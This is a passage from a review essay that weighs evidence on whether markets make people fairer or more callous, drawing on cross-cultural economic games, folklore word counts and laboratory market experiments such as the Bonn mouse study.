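### New Guinea, religion and individual differences

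The two New Guinea populations fit the theory worst. The Au bought almost none of their food and the Sursurunga only 24%, yet both made relatively high Dictator offers. The Au had already stood out in the first round, and the researchers added the Sursurunga to see whether another New Guinea population would do the same.

Henrich and his colleagues replied that New Guinea was now overrepresented in their sample, and that the correlation rises to 0.76 without the Sursurunga and to 0.84 without the Au. This is a fair answer to the objection that the correlation depends on a few odd cases. But the New Guinea results are still evidence that people can learn to share with an anonymous partner where there is hardly any market, as are the first-round results from the Aché and the Lamelara. The 2010 models did not include payoffs to cooperation, so we can't tell from them how much of the variation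 that factor would have explained.

The result for religion is weaker. Followers of Islam or Christianity offered about 6 points more in the Dictator Game and 10 more in the Ultimatum Game. But 89% of the sample followed one of the two, and the rest were concentrated in a few places. When the researchers compared people only with others on the same continent, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, while the effect of market integration remained. They generally found both effects in Africa alone, but called any conclusion about religion tentative.

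This affects the paper's most impressive prediction, which is that a society that goes from buying no food and following a local religion to buying all its food and following a world religion should increase its offers by roughly 23 points in the Dictator Game, 20 in the Ultimatum Game and 11 in the Third-Party Punishment Game. Without religion, the increases are 17, 10 and 11, so half of the predicted change in the Ultimatum Game comes from the less reliable result.

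How much a person relies on buying and selling is also a poor predictor of how much he or she will give. With all the factors included, the models explained between 10 and 14% of the variation in individual offers, depending on the game. That is compatible with the 52% for population averages, because averaging removes most of the differences between neighbors. Henrich replies that norms belong to groups, so the relevant differences should be between communities. He and his colleagues also got similar results when they used each household's own purchases instead of the community average.

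### Unfamiliar cash and partners who may not be strangers

People who have used money all their lives may understand a game involving money differently from people who rarely handle it. The researchers replied that cash had value in every society they studied, since everyone wants at least steel, salt and sugar. They also found that differences in comprehension had no measurable effect on how people played.

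The researchers wanted the cash to make players think of the market, since it suggests a transaction outside lasting relationships. In an article for Evonomics, Henrich calls what the games measure "market norms" and distinguishes them from generosity to family or loyalty to friends. He argues that people in small-scale societies who make low offers are favoring their families and local networks over an anonymous person, which many of them would consider the decent thing to do.

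The partner may not be an outsider, though, since the players come from the same community. In a Hadza camp of about forty people, the anonymous partner must be someone the player knows, and may be a relative. In a Missouri town of 1,800, the partner could easily be a stranger. If the Hadza give little because they put their own people first, it is odd that they give so little to a campmate. Perhaps they don't think of the partner as one of their own when they don't know which campmate it is.

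Players may also doubt that their choices are secret. Henrich's team ran some double-blind sessions, in which the experimenter could not tell who had chosen what, and concluded that differences in how anonymous people felt were unlikely to explain the main findings. In a study among the Tsimane, people played an ordinary Dictator Game and then a second one in which they knew the researchers would announce everyone's offer. The average offer rose only from 41% to 45%. The threat of exposure evidently didn't matter much, although the public game always came second, so practice could have affected the result.

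### When neighboring villages differ as much as societies

That Tsimane study raises a more serious difficulty. Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture sometimes matters*, ran the Dictator Game in nine villages within a few hours' travel of the same market town. Average offers ranged from 28 to 51% across the villages, a spread of 23 points, compared with 21 points across all fifteen populations in the 2010 study, from Tanzania to Missouri.

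Some of this variation is chance. With about 25 givers in each village, nine villages with identical habits would still be expected to show a spread of around 11 points. But the differences were larger than chance could readily explain, and trade did not account for them. Neither the crops a person sold, days spent in town, years of school, nor the village's distance from the market predicted offers. People who spoke and read Spanish fluently, and so presumably had more to do with outsiders, gave about 17 points less than people who knew no Spanish. People in villages with frequent contact with loggers gave about 7 points less than those in other villages.

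Such comparisons cannot refute a theory about much larger differences, because even the most commercial Tsimane village has little market trade. But they do cast doubt on whether a single average represents a whole society. The 2010 figure for the Tsimane, about a quarter of the money, came from two villages. People in the nine villages of the earlier study gave 41% on average, which would put the Tsimane in the upper half of the 2010 range. The predicted 13-point difference between the Tsimane and the Sanquianga is based on their levels of market integration, so it could be correct even though two villages are too few to establish what the Tsimane as a whole would give.

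The anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace found even more variation among the Pahari Korwa, a fairly isolated people in central India who depend on hunting and gathering. According to Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness*, 340 people in 21 villages played the Ultimatum Game. The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014) reports that some villages offered around 30% and others as much as 70%, and that players refused only five offers in all. Lamba and Mace concluded that fairness may not be a cultural norm, or at least not one that a whole people shares.

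Henrich can accept the second half of that conclusion. If a norm is a local equilibrium, neighboring villages can have different ones. In that case, people within a village should mostly agree, and the village should keep its norm for some time. The Tsimane evidence is mixed. People in four villages said the right offer was about 31% on average, while people in Chacal said 63%, so ideas of fairness did vary from place to place. Yet offers varied as much within each village as they did across the whole sample. Researchers also ran the game twice in one community, two years apart, and found no significant relationship between the two sets of offers. Gurven and colleagues suggest that some of the differences may be passing "moods" of small groups rather than stable norms.

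Differences this large also occur where everyone depends on markets. Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, ran Dictator Games in two neighborhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne that were similar in most respects except for poverty. People in the affluent neighborhood gave nearly half the money, while those in the deprived one gave about a tenth, less than any population in the 2010 study. People in both neighborhoods presumably buy almost all their food, so market integration as Henrich measured it would not explain the gap. Low offers in a foraging society might also be partly due to hardship.

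### Which way the influence runs

The correlation could arise even if markets don't make people fairer, because fair-minded people may find it easier to trade. In Evonomics, Henrich answers this objection with a study by Devesh Rustagi of Oromo herders in Ethiopia. Customary rights tie Oromo groups to their land, so a cooperative group can't move closer to a market. The nearest market was a few hours away for some groups and a full day away for others. People who lived closer cooperated more in an anonymous game, even after Rustagi controlled for wealth, literacy, land and other differences. Groups with more cooperators also managed their forests better. Henrich adds that Maarten Voors and colleagues found similar results in Burundi.

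This is better evidence than a comparison of societies that chose their own way of life, but it still leaves other explanations. A place near a market is usually also near roads, officials and outsiders, and any of these could affect how people treat strangers.

In Italy, the sociologist Delia Baldassarri used lost letters instead of games to measure altruism. For *Market integration accounts for local variation in generalized altruism* (2020), she had 5,980 stamped and addressed letters dropped in public places in 188 communities, and counted how many passersby mailed. Unlike players in a game, the people who found the letters didn't have to interpret rules and had no experimenter to impress. They mailed 38% of the letters in the north, 32% in the center and 18% in the south.

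Baldassarri used five measures of market integration in place of the share of calories bought, since almost everyone in the country buys food: economic growth between 1871 and 1951, the presence of a cluster of small exporting firms, the share of people in the workforce, women's share of the workforce, and the ratio of private to public jobs. All five were associated with higher return rates. When she compared places within the same part of the country, four of the associations held, and the one with women's share of the workforce held only where employment was high. Indexes of civic engagement, a popular explanation for the gap between north and south, added no significant explanatory power.

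The letters had different addressees to test whether this kindness extended to outsiders. Passersby returned 29.6% of the letters addressed to people with Italian names and 30.4% of those addressed to Mohamed Hassan, and both rates rose with market integration. People were clearly reading the envelopes, because they returned only 5.8% of the letters addressed to members of Parliament.

Baldassarri acknowledges that her design can't establish causes. Her measures also differ from Henrich's. The share of private jobs in a town doesn't show how much of their food people buy, since a clerk in a ministry buys as much of hers as a clerk in a factory. Towns with many private jobs are also usually prosperous, and people in prosperous towns may mail the letters for reasons unrelated to dealing with strangers. The letters do add evidence that the pattern exists in unobserved daily life, where people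 don't have to interpret an unfamiliar game.

The economists Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz have used American history to study whether access to markets changes moral psychology. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Markets, Culture, and Cooperation in 1850-1920 U.S.* (2025), they describe how the growth of railroads and population gave some counties much better access to markets between 1850 and 1920. The people of a county had limited control over these changes, so it is less likely that trade grew because they were already trusting. Better access increased universalism, tolerance and trust in people generally, and shifted cooperation away from kin.

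Posch and Raz also followed migrants and found that people who moved to more commercial places adapted quickly, especially if they were exposed to commerce. This supports the claim that markets influence people, but it fits less well with the idea that they do so mainly by shaping conscience in childhood. An adult who changes soon after a move has probably learned what the new neighbors expect. The shopkeeper who moves to the airport would learn local custom in the same way, though the custom there would be worse.

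### Norms and inner motives

Henrich and his colleagues say they are mainly interested in fair behavior, whatever mix of motives and expectations produces it. But they give two reasons to think inner motives play a part. First, nobody can punish a low offer in the Dictator Game, yet market integration predicts offers there at least as well as in the other two games. Second, when the researchers added each population's average willingness to punish to their models of the other two games, the estimates for market integration did not change. If people in market societies had offered more because their neighbors were quicker to punish, those estimates should have shrunk.

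These checks make it unlikely that the difference comes from fear of punishment, which in the honest shopkeeper example is *pL*, the expected loss from getting caught. But they can't separate *m*, the shopkeeper's own discomfort, from *n*, the pull of local custom. A Missourian who gives half may want a stranger to have a fair share, or may be doing what people around him do with money that isn't quite theirs.

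Experiments with variations on the Dictator Game suggest that custom strongly influences how people play. María Jiménez-Buedo's *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (2026) reviews several of them. Players give less when they can hide their choices, and they often take money from the other person when the rules allow taking as well as giving. A person with a fixed amount of generosity would do neither. In another study, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber paid people to identify what others would consider appropriate in each version of the game, and their answers explained much of how players behaved in both.

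Jiménez-Buedo objects to the common comparison of these games to a thermometer carried from one society to the next. A thermometer is useful because people have worked out over a long time what temperature is and how the instrument responds to it. Researchers have used the same two games to study altruism, fairness, sensitivity to norms and ethnic bias, often without saying exactly what any of these is. Identical instructions also don't make results comparable if players interpret them differently. When Henrich interviewed Machiguenga players, they described the Ultimatum Game as fun, and those who received low offers thought they had been unlucky in drawing the second role, not that the other player had cheated them. In Jiménez-Buedo's view, they were arguably playing a different game from the one played in Los Angeles.

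She is persuasive about the Machiguenga, whose low offers don't show that they care less about norms than Californians do. Her argument is a weaker objection to the correlation with market trade, because people could plausibly learn from markets to see an anonymous cash transaction as a matter of fairness. But if she is right, the correlation describes which situations people think call for fairness, and two people who care equally about being fair could make very different offers.

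Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action* (2008), compared how the Tsimane played economic games with how they behaved in daily life. Generosity in the games had no robust relationship with how much people shared food, visited, worked for others or contributed to a feast. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* describes the same mismatch in other small-scale societies, although studies in large industrial ones have found a match. That study used a modified game in which hunter-gatherers knew who would receive their gifts, as they would in camp, and their play did correspond to how they cooperated in daily life.

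## Trade, money and morality in the folklore of 943 societies

Even the second round of economic games reached only fifteen populations, and all the players knew they were in a study. Folk tales survive from far more peoples and were not told for research. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, used the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies to ask whether fairness, trust and guilt featured more in the stories of societies with more trade.

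Enke counts a society as exposed to markets if it had trade between communities, money, or both. Henrich's measure, the share of calories bought, is stricter. A people who grew all their own food but traded salt for iron would buy no calories, so only Enke would count them as exposed to markets.

### From a tale to a number

The tales come from a catalogue that the folklorist Yuri Berezkin spent his career compiling. *Folklore* (Michalopoulos and Xue, 2019) introduced it to economists. Berezkin consulted 6,239 books and articles in 32 languages and sorted their contents into 2,564 motifs. A motif is an image or episode that appears in the stories of at least two peoples, such as the oyster whose shell is black because it burned in a great fire. Berezkin recorded which motifs occur in each of 958 groups, and Enke kept the 943 groups with at least five motifs.

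Mosur Venkataswami's *Folktales from India*, published in Madras in 1923, includes a Telugu tale in which a prince has to find a Parijata flower and some rare gems to convince a ruler's daughter that he is worthy of her. Berezkin found in it the motif "Task-giver is a king or a chief," which occurs in 228 traditions. His entry for the Telugu records only that they have this motif, not how popular the tale was or what moral, if any, listeners drew from it.

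Michalopoulos and Xue then used the short descriptions of the motifs to tag them by concept. For each concept, they took a seed word and the 50 words most closely related to it in ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and tagged every motif whose description contained any of these words. The description of the Telugu motif contains "king," so the motif gets that tag. Berezkin lists 56 motifs for the Telugu, so this one adds 1/56, or 1.8 percentage points, to the share of their folklore that concerns kings.

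The measure of trade works the same way. In a motif called "The profitable exchange: gets a bride," found in 79 traditions of the Old World, a person or an animal keeps swapping less valuable things for more valuable ones and ends up with a bride. The motif is tagged "trade" because of the word "exchange." If it were the only trade motif in a tradition with 62 motifs, about the median, Michalopoulos and Xue would calculate a trade share of 1.6%, compared with an average of 0.9%.

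Enke instead calculates what fraction of 30 market concepts, including "market," "money" and "profit," occur anywhere in a society's folklore. The bride motif contains "trade," so it raises that fraction by 1/30 unless another of the society's motifs also contains it. He converts the fraction into standard deviations from the average society and pairs it with the society's score on a moral index, which gives him one of his 943 data points.

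The hero can trade up only if others accept something less valuable in return, so the tale may well teach children to admire a sharp bargain. The index shows only that people told stories about trade.

### Market words and moral words

Enke built four moral indexes with the same method. For prosociality, he subtracted words about selfishness from words about sharing, helping and cooperating. For trust, he used the fraction of trust-related concepts that occur. For moral universalism, he compared concepts such as justice, fairness, equality and tolerance with concepts tied to a group, such as family, homeland, obedience and cohesion. For moral emotions, he counted words related to guilt, shame and anger.

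A society with more recorded tales will have more words of every kind, and Berezkin lists 598 motifs for the Russians but one for the Yeyi of Botswana. Enke therefore adjusted for the number of motifs and compared societies with others on the same continent. A society one standard deviation higher on the markets index scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on prosociality, 0.41 on trust, 0.40 on universalism and 0.44 on moral emotions.

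These relationships are modest. Of the variation that remains after the adjustments, the markets index accounts for about 3% in prosociality, 5% in universalism, 6% in trust and 14% in moral emotions. But they held when Enke compared societies only with others in the same modern country, and when he compared only pairs living less than 100 kilometers apart. They also held when he dropped each world region in turn, adjusted for community size, and cut each word list to two words. His margins of error allow for the fact that peoples with related languages are not independent cases.

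One worry is that some traditions are more about people than others. About half of Berezkin's motifs describe adventures and tricks, and the rest explain the world. If a people's recorded folklore is mostly about the sun and animals, it will contain few words for trade or guilt, whatever their economy and morals. The number of motifs does not capture this difference. It should matter most for trust and moral emotions, which are measured by simple word counts, and less for prosociality and universalism, where Enke compared one group of words with another. The simple counts do correlate more strongly with markets.

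His results for education partly address this concern. He built an education index from 24 words such as "school" and "teacher" to check whether markets were a proxy for modernization in general. Education was associated with more prosociality and less universalism, but not with more trust or moral emotion. If fuller stories raised every count, education should have been associated with more trust and guilt too.

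Words about legal and political institutions were also associated with less universalism. This fits poorly with Bowles's argument that the rule of law and schooling by strangers sustained virtue in market societies. But he had modern courts and public schools in mind, and the judges and teachers in folk tales were probably quite different.

The fourth index, which combines guilt, shame and anger, comes closest to measuring what the games could not, the guilt the shopkeeper would feel at keeping the customer's ten dollars. Shame depends more on being seen, and anger is mostly what her neighbors would feel if they found out. A higher score could therefore mean that people in trading societies had stronger consciences, or that they were quicker to get angry at cheats. The first explanation is a little more likely because people who relied more on markets were no readier to punish in the 2010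 games, but we can't tell which is right from a single index for all three emotions.

### Old trade routes and ecological borders

Enke accepts that morality probably affected trade, and tries to show that trade also affected morality. He uses instrumental variables, a method that isolates the variation in trade that comes from an outside source. The source must affect trade noticeably and have no connection with morality except through trade.

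He uses two such sources. One is how near a society lived to the long-distance trade routes that existed before the years 600 and 1700. The other is ecological diversity, because a people living where forest meets grassland had neighbors with different things to sell. In both cases he argues that people settled where they did for reasons unrelated to their morals, and that the location then affected how much they traded.

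Both sources predict trade. A society one standard deviation nearer to the routes scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the markets index, and a society with one standard deviation more ecological diversity scored 0.11 higher. Together, the two sources narrowly pass the usual test of strength, with values between 10.4 and 13.4 against a rule-of-thumb threshold of 10.

The table gives the estimated change in each moral index, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in the markets index, with 95% confidence intervals. The comparisons within countries also adjust for how people got their food, for education and for distance from the equator.

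| Moral index | Ordinary estimate, same continent | Instrumental estimate, same continent | Ordinary estimate, same country | Instrumental estimate, same country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosociality | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.37) | 0.45 (0.15 to 0.74) | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 1.03 (0.51 to 1.55) |
| Trust | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53) | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.78) | 0.30 (0.17 to 0.44) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.65) |
| Moral universalism | 0.40 (0.19 to 0.61) | 1.32 (0.77 to 1.86) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) | 1.80 (1.11 to 2.48) |
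| Moral emotions | 0.44 (0.33 to 0.54) | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.09) | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.40) | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.57) |

Enke says the two sets of results are consistent. They agree in direction, but the instrumental estimates for universalism are three to four times as large as the ordinary ones, and the instrumental estimate for trust within countries could be zero. One innocent explanation for the larger estimates is that folklore is a noisy record of trade. Noise pulls ordinary estimates toward zero, and instruments can correct for that.

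The less innocent explanation is that the instruments affect morality in other ways, and the method credits markets with the result. Let *b* be the true effect of markets on a moral index, *f* the effect of the instrument on markets, and *d* any effect the instrument has on morality by another path. With a single instrument, the method gives

estimate = *b* + *d*/*f*.

For ecological diversity, *f* is 0.11, so a side effect of only 0.05 standard deviations would add 0.45 to the estimate. That is more than the ordinary estimate for universalism on the same continent. For trade routes, *f* is 0.29, so the same side effect would add 0.17.

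The routes could have affected morality in ways other than through trade. People besides merchants traveled them, and economists mapped them to study how Islam spread. Religions spread moral teaching, and Enke's moral indexes were higher among peoples who believed in a moralizing god, a pattern he used to check the indexes. The routes also carried stories, so a people living near one might have picked up tales about merchants and tales about justice from the same visitors.

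The map of routes also covers only the Old World. Michalopoulos and Xue limited their own analysis of routes to 477 societies there, and found that trade motifs were twice as common within 200 kilometers of a route as farther away. Enke's instrumental estimates include 940 societies from all over the world. Distance to a caravan road in Asia can't have had much effect on how often a people in the Amazon traded.

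Ecological diversity is the better instrument in these respects. It exists on every continent, and people are very unlikely to have settled in ecologically diverse places because they valued fairness. But such places may have brought different peoples together through war and marriage as well as trade. In his later review of research on universalism, Enke lists both ecology and market exposure among the things that shaped it.

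The results were similar with either instrument alone, and a formal test found no conflict between the two. This agreement gives the results some support, because a flaw in the routes would not usually produce the same error as a flaw in ecology. But the test can't detect a flaw they share, and both instruments plausibly measure contact with outsiders of every kind. The evidence makes it less likely that the whole correlation exists because fair-minded peoples choose to trade. It does much less to separate the effects of buying and selling from the other effects of contact with strangers, a problem shared by the evidence from Ethiopian herders who lived near a market. Enke calls his causal evidence tentative, which seems right.

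### What a folk tale can tell us about values

Tales are often impossible to date. For the median society, Berezkin's earliest source is from 1904, but the stories in it may be far older. Michalopoulos and Xue cite an estimate that *Beauty and the Beast* and *Rumpelstiltskin* originated between 2,500 and 6,000 years ago. A society's moral tales could therefore be older than its trade. If so, trade did not produce them, though it may have affected which ones people kept telling.

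Many tales were also borrowed from other peoples. *The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood* recounts that the Brothers Grimm noticed their "German" stories resembled Slavonic, Indian, Persian and Arabic ones. Berezkin's catalogue makes this problem worse because he left out any motif that he found in only one tradition, which removed the stories that were a people's own. Despite this borrowing, the tales still reflect local conditions. Peoples near earthquake zones have more stories about earthquakes, and peoples in cold places have more about ice, even after Michalopoulos and Xue adjust for the stories of the nearest group.

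Early collectors of folklore were often missionaries or curious amateurs, and later ones were more often academics. A missionary may have been more likely to write down a story with a moral, and to work where traders had already gone. Comparing groups within a country only partly addresses this problem, because country accounts for only about 30% of the variation in how many publications cover a group and when the first appeared. Michalopoulos and Xue adjust for both, but Enke's main controls include neither, though they do include the number of motifs.

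The word counts are crude. Stories work through images and events, and Michalopoulos and Xue warn that abstract words like "honesty" and "courage" rarely appear in the catalogue. Any index of such values must therefore rely heavily on related words, and these can be only distantly related. For example, the motifs that count toward "privacy" include ones about a man who understands the language of animals and will die if he reveals his secret. Such errors need not favor trading societies, so they probably weaken the correlations more than they inflate them.

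A more serious problem is that people may preach what they fail to practice. Parents have little reason to tell stories about sharing if everyone shares already. Trading peoples might have told more stories about honesty because trade created new chances to cheat and they had more trouble with dishonesty. Enke acknowledges that his method ignores context, and that a storyteller may mention helping others in order to mock it. His check against belief in a moralizing god doesn't solve the problem, because that belief is also something people profess.

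Michalopoulos and Xue found a better way to measure trust. They hired online workers to read and judge 281 motifs about cheating, deceiving or tricking. Of the 224 that involved antisocial behavior, the trickster got away with it in 46% and failed or was punished in 36%. A word count would not distinguish these endings. Countries in whose folklore tricksters are more often punished have more trusting populations today. A difference of one standard deviation in the tales is associated with a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations in trust. The pattern also holds among children of immigrants in Europe, based on their parents' country of origin. So the endings seem to reflect how people treat each other, or at least how they expect to be treated. Comparing the endings between peoples with more and less trade would be a better test than counting words for trust.

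Jeremy Garrison's recent study draws on ethnographic texts as well as folklore. Ethnographers describe how people live, so their texts could in principle show where conduct differs from the stories, although ethnographers had their own preferences and often arrived centuries after the tales took shape. Garrison also examines hierarchy and attitudes to nature as well as prosociality. Enke's indexes omit nature and cover hierarchy only through words like "obedience," which he counts among the values tied to a group. Garrison's wider range is useful for the old dispute over commerce, because trade could make a people fairer to strangers and also lead them to value forests mainly for timber.

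## Experiments that place people in markets

The studies of economic games and folk tales compare peoples who differ in many ways besides trade. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who trades, so that traders and non-traders should be alike in other respects. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the people who traded were more willing to do harm, which points in the opposite direction from the game studies.

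### A mouse or ten euros

In May 2012, 787 people in Bonn took part in an experiment in which they weighed money against the life of a mouse. In *Morals and Markets*, the economists Falk and Szech (2013) compared people who decided alone with people who traded. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them. If a participant saved a mouse, the experimenters bought it and had it cared for. Before deciding, participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas.

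People in the first group chose between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life, and 46% took the money. Their instructions described a young mouse that could expect to live about two years, according to Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013). In the second group, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and if they agreed, the mouse died. Over ten rounds, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In the third group, seven buyers and nine sellers traded in one market, and 76% of sellers were willing to do so, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. When the goods had no moral significance, people behaved much the same alone and in markets.

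Szech offered several explanations in a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013). Traders can share the guilt, they see others breaking the same norm, and they are thinking about competition and profit. In a large market they can also tell themselves that if they don't trade, someone else will.

The last of these probably contributed least. In the two-person market, a seller could save a round's mouse for certain by refusing to trade, yet the share willing to sell was 26 percentage points higher than among people who decided alone. Adding more traders raised it by only another four points.

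### One decision or ten

People who decided alone made one choice, while the traders had ten rounds in which to sell. Falk and Szech judged each seller by the lowest price they would accept in any round, so a seller who sold once counted the same as one who sold every time. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested whether the extra rounds could explain the result.

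The participants, students in Zurich, could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Of 62 other students, 61 expected most people to call taking the money inappropriate. Some participants bargained in pairs over how to split the 20 francs. Others decided alone which splits to accept, and a passive partner received the rest, so the sums and the number of people were the same in both settings. Half of each group played one round and half played ten.

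The table gives the share of people willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | Deciding alone | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| Ten rounds, by each person's median price | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Falk and Szech had in effect compared the top left figure with the 74.5%, and Bartling and colleagues found almost the same gap when they made that comparison. But when the number of rounds was equal, trading made no significant difference. With about a hundred people in each condition, Bartling and colleagues could have missed an effect of up to about 14 points in the one-round comparison, though probably not one as large as the original 26.

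Trading could also have hidden some selfishness, since a student who would have accepted 8 francs might be offered 12 and appear more scrupulous than he was. Bartling and colleagues therefore also counted everyone who would accept any sum up to 20 francs, and again found no significant difference between trading and deciding alone.

Bartling and colleagues conclude that repetition erodes moral values. "Erodes" seems too strong, since the share of people taking 10 francs or less stayed fairly level from the first round to the tenth. Of the students who decided alone ten times, about 40% gave the same answer every time, and they were no greedier than students who decided once. Among the rest, whose answers varied, 89% would take 10 francs or less in their least generous decision, but only 42% would in their most generous one. Anyone whose answers vary will look worse when judged by the lowest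 of ten prices than by a single price. But students also seemed more selfish than in the one-round version when judged by their median prices, so this can't be the whole explanation. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treated a good deed in one round as permission to behave worse in another.

### What counts as a market

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that Falk and Szech had reversed the labels on their market and individual conditions. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate doesn't bargain. She picks between two prices, much as the people deciding alone chose between €10 and a mouse's life. Buyers and sellers rarely haggle over a fixed sum that both know. On this view, the experiment showed that people behave better in typical markets than in bargaining. The comparison fits supermarkets, but a shopper can share the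 blame with the seller, while the people deciding alone had no one to share it with.

Breyer and Weimann also found that the share of mice killed was nearly the same when people decided alone (45.9%) as in the two-person market (47.7%). Falk and Szech argued that if traders had the same values as people who decided alone, both would be willing to accept €10 in only 21% of pairs (0.459 × 0.459), so only 21% of the mice should have died.

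Breyer and Weimann replied that a trade can happen even if only one person would accept €10, because the two prices need only add up to €20 or less. A seller content with €5, for example, can make a deal with a buyer who holds out for €15. At least one person would accept €10 in 1 − 0.541², or 71%, of pairs. The expected share of dead mice therefore lies between 21% and 71%, depending on how high the other person's price is. The observed 47.7% is well inside this range, so we can't tell from the number of deaths whether trading changed anyone's values.

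Falk and Szech also found that prices in the larger market fell from round to round, which they took as a sign of moral decay. To check this, Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, had 640 students in Innsbruck trade in two kinds of markets. Each deal canceled a donation of measles vaccine in one kind and harmed nobody in the other. Prices in both kinds fell when there were more sellers than buyers, as in the mouse market, and rose when there were more buyers, so falling prices are weak evidence of moral decay.

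Students traded less when trading did harm. With five buyers and five sellers, they made 98% of the possible trades when trading was harmless and 67% when it deprived children of vaccine. With six buyers and four sellers, they still made 93% of the possible trades when trading did harm, partly because there were more buyers than sellers. If one of five buyers refuses to trade with five sellers, one deal is lost, but if one of six buyers refuses and there are only four sellers, another buyer takes his place. A buyer in such a market is right to think that someone else will trade if he doesn't, though the thought may also be a convenient excuse, and more harm can follow without anyone's values getting worse.

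In another experiment, Sutter and his co-authors found that the threat of a fine improved people's behavior both when they decided alone and when they traded. The researchers also tried making people identifiable, which had different effects in the two settings. They attributed this to differences in how responsible people felt, which gives some support to Szech's idea of shared guilt.

### Forty-five experiments on competition

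Researchers can address disputes over experimental design by using many designs at once. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own online tests of whether competition affects moral behavior. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, and the organizers ran 45 of them, chosen at random except that they left out a few whose teams never delivered the software. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

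In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores. Those in the competitive version earned a bonus for reporting a higher score than a rival. In another, people moved sliders on a screen, sometimes for a £10 prize, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, they competed for symbolic medals and could then spend a little of their own money to raise or lower other players' earnings.

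On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If behavior follows a bell curve, a random person from the non-competitive version would behave better than a random competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results differed across designs by more than chance could explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies across designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about three out of ten reasonable designs. A researcher who runs a single experiment, even a very large one, could easily reach the wrong conclusion about competition in general. The half of the designs that the teams had rated highest showed no clear effect.

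In 26 of the 45 experiments, behaving badly improved a person's chances of winning, as with the self-reported puzzles, so the results may not reflect values alone. A competitor who lies may care about honesty as much as anyone else but have more to gain from lying. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that these experiments gave different results from the others, but there were too few designs to detect a modest difference. Competition is also only one part of a market, and everyone in these experiments competed online against strangers.

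McRorie describes experiments in which people cooperated less when a game was called the "Wall Street Game" than when the same game, with identical payoffs, was called the "Community Game." As with the market-style instructions in Hoffman's games, the name probably brought out habits the players already had.

### What remains after the trading stops

Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) objected that the word "erode" implies a lasting change, which the mouse experiment could not show. Falk and Szech observed people only while they were trading, so they couldn't tell whether any change carried over to other settings.

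Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, had already tried to measure what carries over from games to later choices about sharing. He first had people make 24 choices about dividing money with a stranger. Most then played ten rounds of one of four games, and afterward everyone made eight more choices about sharing. In one game, four buyers bid for a single item, and the average bid rose from 7.6 to 9.7 out of a possible 10, so the winner kept almost nothing. In another, people bargained with the same partner for all ten rounds.

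Of the 20 people who played the bidding game, 11 made choices generous enough to count as cooperative or altruistic beforehand, and only 7 did afterward. Among the 19 people who bargained with one partner, the number rose from 3 to 7. It barely changed among people who played no game. These results fit the model of repeated exchange, in which people have reason to help partners they will meet again.

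But the groups were very small. Six of the bidders became less generous and two became more generous. Carpenter reports a probability of 3% for this result, but an ordinary sign test gives 14%, which is weak evidence. The same correction applies to the people who kept one partner. His regressions, which adjust for how generous people were at the start, show a clearer effect of the market, but they include only 79 people. He measured everyone right after the games, so nobody knows whether the bidders were still less generous the next day.

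### Six weeks of owning shares

Outside the laboratory, researchers can give people a stake in a market for longer. *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, by Margalit and Shayo, describes an experiment with 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never owned shares. Because people who choose to invest often already have higher incomes or more faith in markets, Margalit and Shayo assigned participants at random to different treatments and gave them substantial sums to invest over six weeks.

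Investing in stocks moved people to the right on questions of merit, deservingness and personal responsibility, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020). In an earlier draft, Margalit and Shayo (2017) reported shifts in views on redistribution and on whether luck or merit explains success. Participants also became more supportive of privatizing national insurance.

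Margalit and Shayo's experiment is good evidence that taking part in a market can change opinions within six weeks. But they asked what people thought others deserved, and someone who comes to believe that the rich have earned their money may treat strangers the same as before. Whether the change was for the better also depends on the reader's politics. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether commerce makes people gentler, as Montesquieu claimed, or callous, as Marx claimed.

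Before the 2015 Israeli election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to likely voters and gave them an incentive to trade for up to seven weeks. Their votes shifted toward parties more supportive of the peace process, so shares don't always move people to the right, either. Perhaps people who follow an asset's price learn what affects it, which in Israel includes the risk of war.

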